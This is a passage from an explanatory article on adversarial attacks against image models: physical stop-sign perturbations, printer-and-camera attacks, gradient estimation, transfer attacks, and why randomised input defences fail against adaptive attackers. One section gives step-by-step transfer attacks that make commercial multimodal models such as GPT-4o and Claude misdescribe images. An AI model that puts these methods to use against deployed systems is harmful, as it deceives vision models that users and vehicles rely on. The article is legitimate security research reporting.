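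The model labelled the unaltered printed objects correctly every time. Many of the baseball's other wrong labels were close to the target label, such as "coffee".

The perturbations for the three-dimensional objects were about 100 times as large as those for flat pictures, measured by average distance per pixel (0.0059 compared with 0.000056). Athalye and colleagues measured this distance in a colour space based on human perception, so the numbers don't translate directly into brightness steps. Some changes were imperceptible and others noticeable. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) wrote that OpenAI's rotation-proof cat had obviously been tampered with, but that the version that only had to survive zooming would probably pass unnoticed.

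The attack also takes more computation. With 40 poses per step, as in the three-dimensional experiments, the model has to run forwards and backwards 40 times for each change to the texture. Athalye and colleagues reused up to 80 per cent of the poses from one step to the next, but this saves only the work of setting up new poses.

### Why the range of movements matters

EOT optimises the perturbation for the movements the attacker samples, and Athalye and colleagues give no guarantee for others. Suppose the picture in the example has a fourth position, where the margin is 0.8 − (−a − b − c). The perturbation (1, 1, 1) raises this margin from 0.8 to 3.8, so the attack makes the model's output favour the correct label more strongly.

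When the fourth position is added to the average, the four gradients cancel exactly, and no perturbation lowers the average margin. Real gradients rarely cancel so completely, but Athalye and colleagues report the same tendency, with a wider range of transformations requiring a larger perturbation. At the extreme, no perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

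Attackers therefore restrict the range of transformations to those they expect to meet. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) uses EOT against traffic-sign recognition. It limits changes of perspective to 35 degrees either way because overly complex transformations make it hard for the optimisation to find a suitable perturbation.

The turtle shows that a perturbation can survive almost any angle, but it provides little evidence that one can survive the changes in distance on which the original claim mainly rested. The turtle's simulated camera distance varied by a fifth, whereas the distance in the A4 experiment tripled, and the distance to a real sign changes far more as a car approaches.

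### The stop signs again

Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, tested their attacks on real stop signs viewed from a moving car. They optimised the perturbations over a set of photographs instead of computer-generated movements. A poster that looked like a faded stop sign produced the target label in 100 per cent of the sampled frames, and stickers resembling abstract art did so in 84.8 per cent.

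However, the model was a classifier, and the experimenters cropped each frame to the sign before running the model on it. In their October 2017 reply, Lu and colleagues objected that cropping and resizing remove most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to locate the sign and rarely places its box exactly, so the pattern also shifts inside the box. They ran YOLO and another standard detector, Faster R-CNN, on the same videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones, although Lu and colleagues published example frames and videos instead of counts.

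Two months later, three of the four researchers did fool a detector, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They took frames from videos shot by a camera approaching stop signs and marked the corners of each sign by hand. They then mapped the gradients from all the frames back to one flat picture of a sign, averaged them, and changed the picture in signed steps of one brightness level. This is the same principle as EOT, with recorded views instead of random ones.

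When they inserted the first altered sign digitally into new videos, Faster R-CNN missed it in all 25 test frames. They then printed three designs, stuck them on a real 30-inch sign and drove past. For comparison, they counted how often the detector found an unaltered sign nearby:

| Design | Altered sign detected | Unaltered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65% | 58% |
| Second | 43% | 48% |
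| Third, with the most extreme changes | 37% | 74% |

Only the third design had a clear effect, and that effect depended on the surroundings. Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames when it was in front of trees, but in 48 of 51 when it was against the sky and at close range. The unaltered signs were smaller, so the comparison with them is rough.

Tiny changes could fool the detector on a single picture, but every pattern that worked across views was conspicuous. Lu and colleagues suggest that tiny perturbations work by adding up many small numerical effects, which movement easily disturbs, while large ones contain patterns the network recognises. This fits the earlier finding that averaging over many altered copies of one picture produces shapes similar to those in universal perturbations.

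*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a 2018 critique, argues that an attacker who is free to make such visible changes would find it easier to cover the stop sign with a bag or knock it over.

### Printing and photographing inside the optimisation

Changes can be much less visible if the attacker knows exactly how the picture will reach the model. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the printed-photo experiment of 2016 but put the printer and the camera inside the attack. Writing d for everything that happens between the file and the model's input, the attacker wants to raise the loss of

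f(d(x + δ)).

The difficulty is that nobody has a formula for d, so backpropagation can't pass through it. The attack avoids this by using the real d in the forward pass and pretending in the backward pass that d changes nothing:

1. Print the current altered picture, photograph it and crop the photograph.
2. Run the model on the photograph and compute the gradient at its pixels.
3. Apply the signs of that gradient to the corresponding pixels of the digital file.
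4. Clip the changes to the budget and print again.

This is called a straight-through estimator. It works because brightening a pixel in the file usually brightens the same spot in the photograph. When it does, the gradient's sign is right, though its size may be wrong, and PGD uses only the sign. Xu and colleagues claim that the sign is always accurate, but they also admit that some photographs were not cropped exactly, and a misaligned crop assigns derivatives to the wrong pixels.

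They used six ImageNet pictures, a ResNet-50 classifier, an office laser printer and a hand-held phone. The whole experiment took 113 printouts. Without a perturbation, the model labelled five of the six pictures correctly, both in digital form and in print. After 12 steps of PGD, the numbers of correct labels were:

| Budget (of 255) | Ordinary PGD: digital / printed | PGD through the printer and camera: digital / printed |
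|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 / 3 | 5 / 2 |
| 4 | 0 / 3 | 3 / 0 |
| 8 | 0 / 3 | 3 / 0 |
| 16 | 0 / 2 | 3 / 0 |

With a budget of only 4, the new attack fooled the model on every printed picture. But when Xu and colleagues fed the same files directly to the model, it still labelled three to five of them correctly. The attack is optimised only on the loss from the photographs, so it favours changes that work after the printer has altered the colours and the camera has added its own distortions, whether or not they work without those distortions. Ordinary PGD is optimised on the digital files, so it favours changes that work there, just as (1, −1, 1) worked only in the centre.

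The experiment used only six pictures, and each result comes from a single photograph. It shows that tiny changes can survive a printer and a camera, but not that they survive a change of viewpoint, because a program used markers on the page to correct the perspective. Xu and colleagues leave combining their method with EOT to future work.

They also tested altered posters in 20 street scenes from a driving simulator. Faster R-CNN's average precision, a score for how well it finds vehicles and pedestrians, fell from 43.3 per cent with an unaltered poster to 33.2 per cent with a budget of 2 and 4.2 per cent with a budget of 8.

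### Universal perturbations trained over movements

An attacker can average over pictures and movements at the same time. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, have in mind a transparent sticker on a camera lens, which adds the same pattern to everything the camera sees but may sit slightly crooked. Only the pattern moves, so the model receives x + T(δ), and the attack raises

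the average over x and T of J(x + T(δ), y).

Their method, RobustUAP, draws 738 transformations at a time. This number comes from a standard bound. To estimate a success rate to within ψ, with a probability of error of at most φ, it is enough to draw

n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

samples, which gives 738 when both are 0.05. The method keeps adjusting the pattern on each batch of pictures until it works for a large enough share of the samples. Xu and Singh compared it with an ordinary universal perturbation and with simple gradient averaging over random pictures and movements. They counted the share of random transformations after which the pattern still fooled Inception v3 on at least 60 per cent of ImageNet pictures:

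| Transformations | Ordinary universal | Simple averaging | RobustUAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 20° either way | 0.0% | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| Small shifts | 35.9% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Rotation up to 10°, shifts, shearing, scaling and brightness | 0.0% | 63.1% | 86.4% |

Universal perturbations therefore don't necessarily survive rotation, even though they tolerate shifts better than per-image ones. A pattern that fools the model on 59 per cent of pictures still counts as failing this test. Xu and Singh had no equipment for printing transparent stickers, so all these results are digital.

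Their experiments also show that a pattern can fail on distortions outside the sampled range. One trained on simulated fog passed the test in 95.2 per cent of cases with fog, but in only 0.1 per cent with the combination in the last row of the table. Training on a broad mixture of basic distortions of colour, shape and frequency gave a pass rate of at least 58.3 per cent on every type they tested, but the rate on fog fell to 78.8 per cent.

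### Recent physical tests

*AdvScene* (2026) describes EOT as the method physical attacks commonly use, but says evaluation of these attacks is still limited. Most of the recent tests use patches, which cover part of an object with a conspicuous pattern, so these tests don't show that small changes to a whole picture survive equally well.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), printed patches 24 centimetres wide hid people from detectors. They worked best from straight ahead and less well from 30 degrees to either side, though still acceptably by the paper's standard. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports similar success rates across viewing angles for patches along the edges of traffic signs. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), the patches beat an older design at most distances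 and angles, but their performance varied in ways that viewpoint alone didn't explain. The paper suggests lighting and the imaging process as further causes.

Tests are more informative when they use viewpoints that the attacker didn't optimise for. *VIPA* (2026), an attack that projects patterns onto objects, tests on separate viewpoints spread over the half-circle in front of the scene.

### Commercial cars

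An attack that fools a detector in a few frames may not fool a car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently deceived one commercial system in real driving. But in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested more broadly, trying to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four commercial car models. They found no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers, although one function of some cars failed every time.

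The attackers had to compute the patterns on other models, which explains part of the drop. Wang and colleagues also found that commercial systems commonly remember a sign once they have detected it, until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. If it succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, the sign stays hidden with probability

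pⁿ.

With p = 0.9 and n = 20, this is only 12 per cent. Successive frames resemble each other, so the moments aren't independent and the true figure would be higher. But when Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50 to 90 per cent succeeded at most 6.6 per cent of the time, even with full access to the model.

This supports the 2017 claim for hidden signs, because a single correct detection can be enough. Lu and colleagues only partly anticipated this reason with their majority vote. For fake signs, the same memory helps the attacker, who has to succeed only once. In the same calculation, an attack with a 10 per cent chance of working at each of the 20 moments has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of making the car register a sign that isn't there.

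## Does tailoring to one image still pay when the target model is hidden?

An attacker who can't read a model's weights can still compute a perturbation for one picture. He can query the model with many slightly different versions of it and estimate the gradient from the outputs, or he can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the hidden one. Tailoring should keep its advantage when the attacker uses queries, because he still optimises on the hidden model itself, but each picture takes hundreds or thousands of queries. The advantage usually shrinks with transfer, and in some tests a perturbation shared by many pictures did better than a tailored one.

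### Estimating the gradient from the model's outputs

Suppose the hidden model returns a score for every class, so the attacker can compute the loss J. To estimate the derivative for value i, he raises that value by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and compares the two losses:

gᵢ ≈ [J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. This takes two queries per value, or 301,056 for an AlexNet-sized picture. Ten steps of PGD would need more than three million.

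Natural evolution strategies (NES) need far fewer queries because they change all the values at once. The attacker draws m lists u₁, …, uₘ of random numbers and computes

g ≈ (1/m) · Σ {[J(x + σuₖ) − J(x − σuₖ)] / 2σ} · uₖ,

where σ is a small constant. The part in curly brackets is the slope of the loss along uₖ. If the loss rises in that direction, the estimate moves towards uₖ, and if it falls, the estimate moves away. In each term, a value's own influence pushes its entry the right way on average, while the influence of all the other values acts as noise that shrinks as m grows.

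With 50 random directions, or 100 queries, the estimate would get only about 50.7 per cent of the signs right in the earlier linear example, which has 150,528 weights of 0.01 or −0.01. A signed step of one brightness level would then move the score by about 0.09, compared with 5.9 for the true gradient and typically 0.015 for random signs. Ten such steps, with new directions each time, would move it by about 0.86, enough to close the dog's margin of 0.8. The attacker would have used 1,000 queries instead of 301,056, but some values would have changed by up to ten brightness levels instead of one.

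Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, works without estimating a gradient. It changes a randomly placed square of the picture by as much as the budget allows, sends one query, and keeps the change only if the margin has fallen. The squares shrink as the attack progresses.

*Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (Xiang, Su and colleagues, 2021) measured how many queries NES needs. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and at most 10,000 queries per picture, NES succeeded on 95.7 per cent of pictures against an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, using 1,827 queries on average. It succeeded on only 8.4 per cent against a classifier that randomly resizes and pads every picture. With that classifier, the two losses in each pair differ mostly because of the random resizing, so their difference is a poor estimate of the slope.

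### Fitting the substitute too closely

Transferring a perturbation from a substitute model requires no queries to the hidden model, but the attack that works best on the substitute may work less well on the hidden one. Xiang and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception v3, the substitute, and tested them on Inception v4. PGD succeeded on 100 per cent of pictures on Inception v3 and 24.8 per cent on Inception v4, while the single-step attack succeeded on 79.9 per cent and 35.6 per cent. Single-step perturbations also survived printing better in the experiments described earlier, probably for a similar reason.

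An attack can rely on responses that only the substitute has, just as it can rely on one alignment with the pixel grid. Let a and b be the changes to two pixels, each between −1 and 1:

| Model and position | Margin | With (1, 1) | With (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute, original position | 0.8 − (a + 2b) | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| Substitute, shifted picture | 0.8 − (a − 2b) | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Hidden model | 0.8 − (a − b) | 0.8 | −0.2 |

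The perturbation (1, 1) works best on the substitute in the original position, but it has no effect on the hidden model. If the attacker averages the substitute's gradients over the two positions, the gradients at the second pixel cancel. This leaves (1, 0), a weaker perturbation that works in all three cases.

The example assumes that the parts of the gradient that change with position are also the parts that differ between models. Xiang and colleagues give a reason to expect some overlap. Running a classifier f on a moved picture T(x + δ) is the same as running a different classifier, f with T as an extra first layer, on the unmoved picture. Surviving a rotation is therefore a form of transfer. However, a real second model differs from the substitute by more than an extra first layer, so a perturbation that survives rotation may still fail on another model.

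Recent work on models that combine images and text gives similar explanations. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that raising the loss on the substitute further doesn't necessarily help on other models. They argue that transfer improves when the attack ends in a flat region, where the loss stays high if conditions change slightly. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes weak transfer to attacks that match only the features in the substitute's final layer.

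### Moving the picture during the optimisation

The diverse-input method randomly resizes the picture and pads its border before computing the gradient. In their tests, Xiang and colleagues applied this change with a probability of 0.7 at each step. The method uses one random version per step, whereas EOT averages many, so the averaging happens over the course of the attack and each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary PGD.

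The translation-invariant method computes one gradient, for the unshifted picture, and uses it to approximate the gradients at slightly shifted pictures. Shifting these gradients back to the original position, as EOT does, gives shifted copies of the same gradient, and averaging the copies gives a blurred version of it.

Averaging the four-pixel gradient used earlier, (−2, 1, 0.5, −0.5), with copies shifted one pixel left and right, with wrap-around, gives about (−0.50, −0.17, 0.33, −0.67). The second sign changes from plus to minus. If the model's gradient stays in place, a step along the new signs raises the loss by 2, compared with 4 for the original signs. But averaged over the three positions, the new signs raise the loss by 1.67, compared with 1.33 for the original signs.

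Xiang and colleagues extended this to rotation and zoom with polar coordinates, which locate each pixel by its angle around the image's centre and its distance from that centre. A rotation adds the same angle to every pixel, so it is a shift in these coordinates. A zoom is only approximately a shift, because it moves distant pixels further than near ones. The affine-invariant attack blurs the gradient, converts it to polar coordinates, blurs it again, converts it back and takes a signed step. Its perturbations are smoother and contain circular patterns.

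With a budget of 16/255 and perturbations computed on Inception v3, the success rates were:

| Attack | Inception v3, upright | Inception v3, rotated 30° | Inception v4, upright | Inception v4, rotated 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 56.8% | 24.8% | 36.8% |
| PGD, affine-invariant | 100% | 84.6% | 40.9% | 74.3% |
| Diverse inputs | 100% | 94.6% | 75.4% | 83.1% |
| Diverse inputs, affine-invariant | 99.9% | 95.3% | 72.6% | 90.6% |
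| EOT | 82.3% | 82.4% | 50.3% | 51.6% |

The methods that made perturbations survive rotation on Inception v3 also improved transfer to Inception v4. Random resizing accounted for most of the gain, and blurring added little on Inception v3. On upright pictures, the affine-invariant version transferred slightly less well than diverse inputs alone. Attack success rates on Inception v4 rise with rotation, probably because the model classifies rotated pictures by a smaller margin even before the attack.

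Producing 1,000 adversarial pictures took 566 seconds with the affine-invariant version of diverse inputs and 56,580 seconds with EOT, which used 50 random versions in each of 50 steps. The affine-invariant method took 99 per cent less time, but the comparison of success rates is unfair to EOT. With full access to the model, EOT succeeded on 82.3 per cent of upright pictures and PGD on all of them, which suggests that Xiang and colleagues hadn't tuned EOT well.

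They also printed and photographed the pictures. With a rotation of about 15 degrees and a scale of 0.8, Inception v3 correctly labelled 18.0 per cent of the EOT pictures, 15.3 per cent of those made with diverse inputs, and 5.6 per cent of those made with the affine-invariant version. Printing itself causes errors, so only the differences between the attacks are informative.

The blurring was more useful against models with defences. Xiang and colleagues computed perturbations on three substitutes together and tested them on six defended classifiers. The average success rate was 64.0 per cent with diverse inputs, 67.6 per cent with translation-invariant blurring added and 72.9 per cent with the affine-invariant version. The affine-invariant version averaged 60.7 per cent with a single substitute, so using three helped as well.

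An attacker can also use a transferred perturbation as the starting point for queries. Against the adversarially trained classifier, starting NES from an affine-invariant perturbation raised its success rate from 95.7 to 99.4 per cent and cut the average number of queries from 1,827 to 183. Against the classifier that randomly resizes its input, success rose from 8.4 to 91.7 per cent, but the transferred perturbations alone reached 90.7 per cent, so the queries added only one percentage point.

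### Misdescribed pictures on commercial models

M-Attack, from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, applies random movement to models that answer in text. The attacker wants a commercial model to describe his picture as if it showed the content of a second one. The substitutes are three CLIP encoders, networks trained to match pictures with captions. The attack repeats these steps 300 times:

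1. Crop the altered picture at random, keeping at least half of its area, and enlarge the crop to full size.
2. Compute the crop's features with each encoder and compare them with the features of the second picture or a crop of it.
3. Change the pixels by one brightness level in the direction that raises the average similarity.
4. Clip the total change to the budget.

The commercial model then describes both pictures. As in the tests on commercial models described earlier, a similarity rating above 0.3 counts as success. On 100 pictures, the success rates were:

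| Budget (of 255) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

With the largest budget, the attack also succeeded on 95 per cent of pictures for GPT-4.5, 94 per cent for o1 and 37 per cent for Claude 3.7. These are high rates for attackers who never queried the models while computing the perturbations. But the descriptions rarely contained all the keywords that people had given a picture, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o's did so in 13 per cent of cases, Gemini 2.0's in 11 per cent and Claude 3.5's in 3 per cent.

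Li, Zhao and colleagues also found direct evidence of overfitting. Without crops, the altered picture's features were closest to the second picture's on the substitute models, but the attack did worst on the commercial models. Random rotations and shifts worked reasonably well in place of crops, while random colour changes did much worse. Moving the picture content therefore matters more than just adding random variation.

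### Why a later test found 8 per cent

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, re-tested M-Attack alongside FOA-Attack, which also matches local features and adjusts each substitute's weight during the attack. In targeted attacks on four closed models, M-Attack averaged 8.4 per cent and FOA-Attack 9.8 per cent on Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with human-written captions. On ImageNet pictures, against the same models, the two attacks averaged 44.5 and 47.7 per cent.

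Lu and colleagues had also included M-Attack in their January 2026 comparison of universal and per-image attacks. Its success rates in the original tests and in these two later ones were:

| Model | 2025, threshold 0.3 | January 2026, threshold 0.3 | March 2026, ImageNet, threshold 0.5 | March 2026, Flickr30K, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 91.2% | 57.6% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 80.3% | 49.2% | 5.0% |
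| Claude | 29% | 14.5% | 3.5% | 8.9% |

Every test used a budget of 16/255, so the budget can't explain the differences. Newer models don't explain them either, since M-Attack succeeded more often on GPT-5 (67.6 per cent) than on GPT-4o in the March test on ImageNet pictures. The Claude row is harder to interpret because Lu and colleagues apparently used a later version than the other two groups.

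The change in threshold probably explains most of the drop from over 90 to 57.6 per cent on GPT-4o. The first three columns use source pictures from the same collection, made for a 2017 competition, and the two tests with a threshold of 0.3 agree closely on GPT-4o and Gemini. Many descriptions apparently resemble the attacker's target enough to score 0.3 but not 0.5.

The further drop on Flickr30K must have another cause, because the threshold stayed the same. There, the judge compared the model's answer with human captions instead of the model's own description of the target picture. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest this lowers the rates because each picture has five captions from different perspectives, and one short answer can't cover them all.

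Their results for untargeted attacks support this only in part. An untargeted attack succeeds if the similarity to the original picture's description falls below 0.5, so captions that are hard to match should make success easier. This happened with a very weak attack, Chain of Attack, whose average rose from 13.5 per cent on ImageNet to 25.3 per cent on Flickr30K. But M-Attack's average fell from 78.7 to 35.8 per cent. The scoring can't explain that fall, so the perturbations must have had less effect on the Flickr30K pictures.

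Using more varied substitute models helped on both collections. MPCAttack, proposed by Li, Xu and colleagues, combines a CLIP encoder with one from a model that answers in text and another trained on pictures without captions. It averaged 63.4 per cent on ImageNet and 19.1 per cent on Flickr30K, but only 8.2 and 15.5 per cent respectively on Claude 3.5.

### One picture or many

With full access to the target model, the best per-image perturbations can't do worse than the best universal one. This isn't guaranteed when the attack is transferred to a hidden model, because the attacker optimizes the perturbation for a substitute. Sharing a perturbation across images makes it weaker on the substitute, but it can also average out responses specific to the substitute, as random movement does.

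For ImageNet classifiers, the earlier evidence favoured tailoring, since Park and colleagues found that per-image perturbations transferred better than universal ones for every target class. On commercial models, the closest comparison is the one by Lu and colleagues described earlier. With groups of five pictures instead of 20, the targeted success rates on the pictures used in the optimisation were:

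| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack, one picture | 93.0% | 85.4% | 18.0% |
| FOA-Attack, shared by five pictures | 72.0% | 62.0% | 18.0% |
| TarVRoM-Attack, shared by five pictures | 98.0% | 90.0% | 28.0% |

With FOA-Attack's optimisation, a perturbation shared across images scored more than 20 points lower than per-image ones on GPT-4o and Gemini, where the attack transferred well, but no lower on Claude, where it transferred badly. TarVRoM-Attack's shared perturbation beat the per-image attack on all three models, but this doesn't show that sharing is better in itself. The method also compares each altered picture with several views of the target picture at every step and starts from a perturbation prepared in advance on many targets. A per-image attack could use both improvements.

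The advantage also depends on the pictures. In the untargeted tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, X-Transfer, a universal attack, succeeded on 49.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures on average over the four closed models, compared with 78.7 per cent for M-Attack. On Flickr30K, X-Transfer did better, with 46.9 per cent to M-Attack's 35.8. X-Transfer's nearly constant rate fits a pattern that doesn't depend on the picture, although the scoring on Flickr30K also raised the rates of weak attacks. The reversal may reflect the choice of substitute models as much as the difference between one picture and many, because X-Transfer selects its substitutes from a large pool while M-Attack always uses the same three.

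## Does rotating or shifting the input protect a model?

Moving a picture before classifying it protects a model well against attackers who don't expect the movement, but poorly against those who do. In their first tests, two well-known defences of this kind correctly labelled up to about 60 and 99 per cent of adversarial pictures. Their accuracy fell to zero when other researchers included the movements in the attack. Movement also causes errors on unperturbed pictures.

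Developers can use movement in two ways. They can transform each picture at random before the model sees it, often several times, and average the predictions:

F(x) = average over T of p(T(x)),

where T is a random transformation and p is the model's list of class probabilities. Or they can build a detector, which classifies several transformed copies and rejects the picture if their labels disagree. Both methods assume that movement disturbs adversarial pictures much more than ordinary ones.

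### Cropping, resizing and padding

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues took 30 random 90 × 90 pixel crops from each 224 × 224 picture, enlarged them to full size and averaged the predictions. They also tried image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs, so none of the attacker's pixels remain.

They attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with four methods, including DeepFool and the attack by Carlini and Wagner. Averaging over crops gave the correct label for 40 to 60 per cent of the adversarial pictures, and quilting for 30 to 40 per cent. A defence could achieve at most 76 per cent, the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures. The attackers knew the network's weights but not that it had a defence.

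Guo and colleagues also compared cropping with adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered by a single-step attack. Under DeepFool, the network that used cropping classified 44.9 per cent of images correctly, compared with 1.8 per cent for the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network did better under the single-step attack, classifying 69.2 per cent correctly, compared with 49.5 per cent with cropping. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the transformation from the attacker gave their defence an advantage. Cropping also lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 65.4 per cent.

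Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, changed the picture much less. They enlarged each 299-pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. They tested this on pictures that the networks had labelled correctly before the attack. In the harder test, the attacker optimised over 21 of the combinations. Inception v3 labelled these shares correctly:

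| Attack | No defence | Defence, attacker unaware | Defence, attacker uses 21 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, budget of 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 62.9% |

The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by only 2.7 points. A network that also had adversarial training did better, classifying 86.1 per cent of pictures correctly under Carlini and Wagner's attack in the harder test.

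Changing a picture's size by one pixel undid most iterative attacks. Xie and colleagues computed perturbations for pictures 330 pixels wide and then enlarged the pictures to 331, which moves the edges by only half a pixel. Inception v3 correctly labelled 99.4 per cent of the enlarged DeepFool pictures and 97.8 per cent of the Carlini and Wagner ones.

Random resizing combined with adversarial training came second among 107 defences in a 2017 competition. It scored 0.924 over 156 attacks, while adversarial training alone scored 0.773.

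### Attacks that include the defence

An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence, including which transformations it can apply and how often, but the attacker doesn't know which one the defence will draw for a given picture. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack on all 12,528 combinations as "computationally impossible".

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used EOT, which needs only a few random transformations at each step rather than all of them. With a budget of 8/255, this reduced Inception v3's accuracy to zero from 32.8 per cent, the lowest figure Xie and colleagues had found. The attack also produced the chosen label for every picture, even though it counted as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten random draws.

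The number of possible transformations matters little because the attacker needs only an average over them. By the bound Xu and Singh used, 738 random draws give a good estimate of a success rate, whether there are 12,528 combinations or a billion. The attack becomes harder when the gradient varies more from one draw to the next, since the attacker then needs more draws for a reliable average.

Some of the transformations that Guo and colleagues used, such as quilting, have no useful derivative. For these, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The straight-through estimator from the experiment with a printer and a camera runs the backward pass as if the transformation changed nothing. BPDA extends it by allowing any smooth approximation of the transformation in the backward pass. For random transformations without a derivative, Athalye and colleagues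 combined BPDA with EOT.

Under the smallest perturbation limit that Guo and colleagues had considered, these attacks reduced the accuracy of their strongest defence to zero. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on making gradients hard to use. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

### Why unaware attacks flatter a defence

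An attacker unaware of the defense computes the perturbation for the undefended model f, but the defended model F classifies the perturbed image. The test therefore measures how well the perturbation transfers from f to F, which is weak evidence of how hard F is to attack directly.

Suppose the defence puts the three-pixel picture from the discussion of EOT in one of its three positions at random. The model is then correct two times in three under the perturbation computed for the centre, but never under the one computed for all three positions.

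Both perturbations use the same budget, so the 67 per cent accuracy in the first case is due to the attacker not knowing about the defence. The defence still helps in this example, because the attacker needs three times as large a budget to succeed in every position as in the centre alone. A test with an unaware attacker can't measure this benefit, because it shows how one particular perturbation fails without showing how large the best one must be to succeed.

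Athalye and colleagues list signs that a test has underestimated the attacker:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than one with them.
- Random search finds adversarial pictures that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, or an unlimited one doesn't raise it to 100 per cent.

In Xie and colleagues' harder test, Inception v3 kept 32.8 per cent accuracy against the single-step attack but 62.9 per cent against Carlini and Wagner's much stronger method. The single-step attack used its whole perturbation budget of 10, while DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's method normally stop just past the decision boundary. Those thin margins probably account for part of the defence's high scores.

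### A barrage of transformations

In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies several randomly chosen transformations, including zooming, swirling, noise, colour changes and JPEG compression, in random order and with random settings. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the number of sequences of k transformations out of n as n!/(n − k)!. With five out of ten, that is 30,240, before counting the settings. The textbook argues that this variety makes it very hard for an attacker to prepare, but the sampling argument above also applies to BaRT.

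Raff and colleagues tested BaRT against an adaptive attack that, according to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), combined EOT with BPDA. They reported that BaRT's accuracy under attack was 24 times that of adversarial training.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, showed that this attack was too weak. BPDA needs an approximation of each transformation, and Raff and colleagues had trained small networks to provide them. In these networks, an output pixel can depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away. A crop of a 224-pixel picture can move content much further than that, so the network can't reproduce it. The attack also computes its gradient through several approximations in a row, so one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient.

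Raff and colleagues couldn't release their code, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. With a budget of 16/255 and 40 steps of PGD, the accuracies were:

| Gradient of the transformations | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 with exact derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained approximations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
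| Treated as changing nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, approximations elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact | – | 26.1% |

The attack was less effective with the trained approximations than when it ignored the transformations. Using exact derivatives wherever they existed halved the accuracy of the full defence, although the defence itself had not changed.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this type they could. They chose from 33 transformations and tuned their strengths and frequencies automatically to maximise accuracy under attack. They also designed a new attack with a different loss and optimiser, chosen to cope better with gradients that vary from draw to draw:

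| Attack | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Imagenette, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| Ordinary EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, a developer who stopped at ordinary EOT would have reported 70.8 per cent robust accuracy for a defence that offers almost no protection. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark for defences without randomness, was even weaker than EOT, so a good score under it is poor evidence that a randomised defence works.

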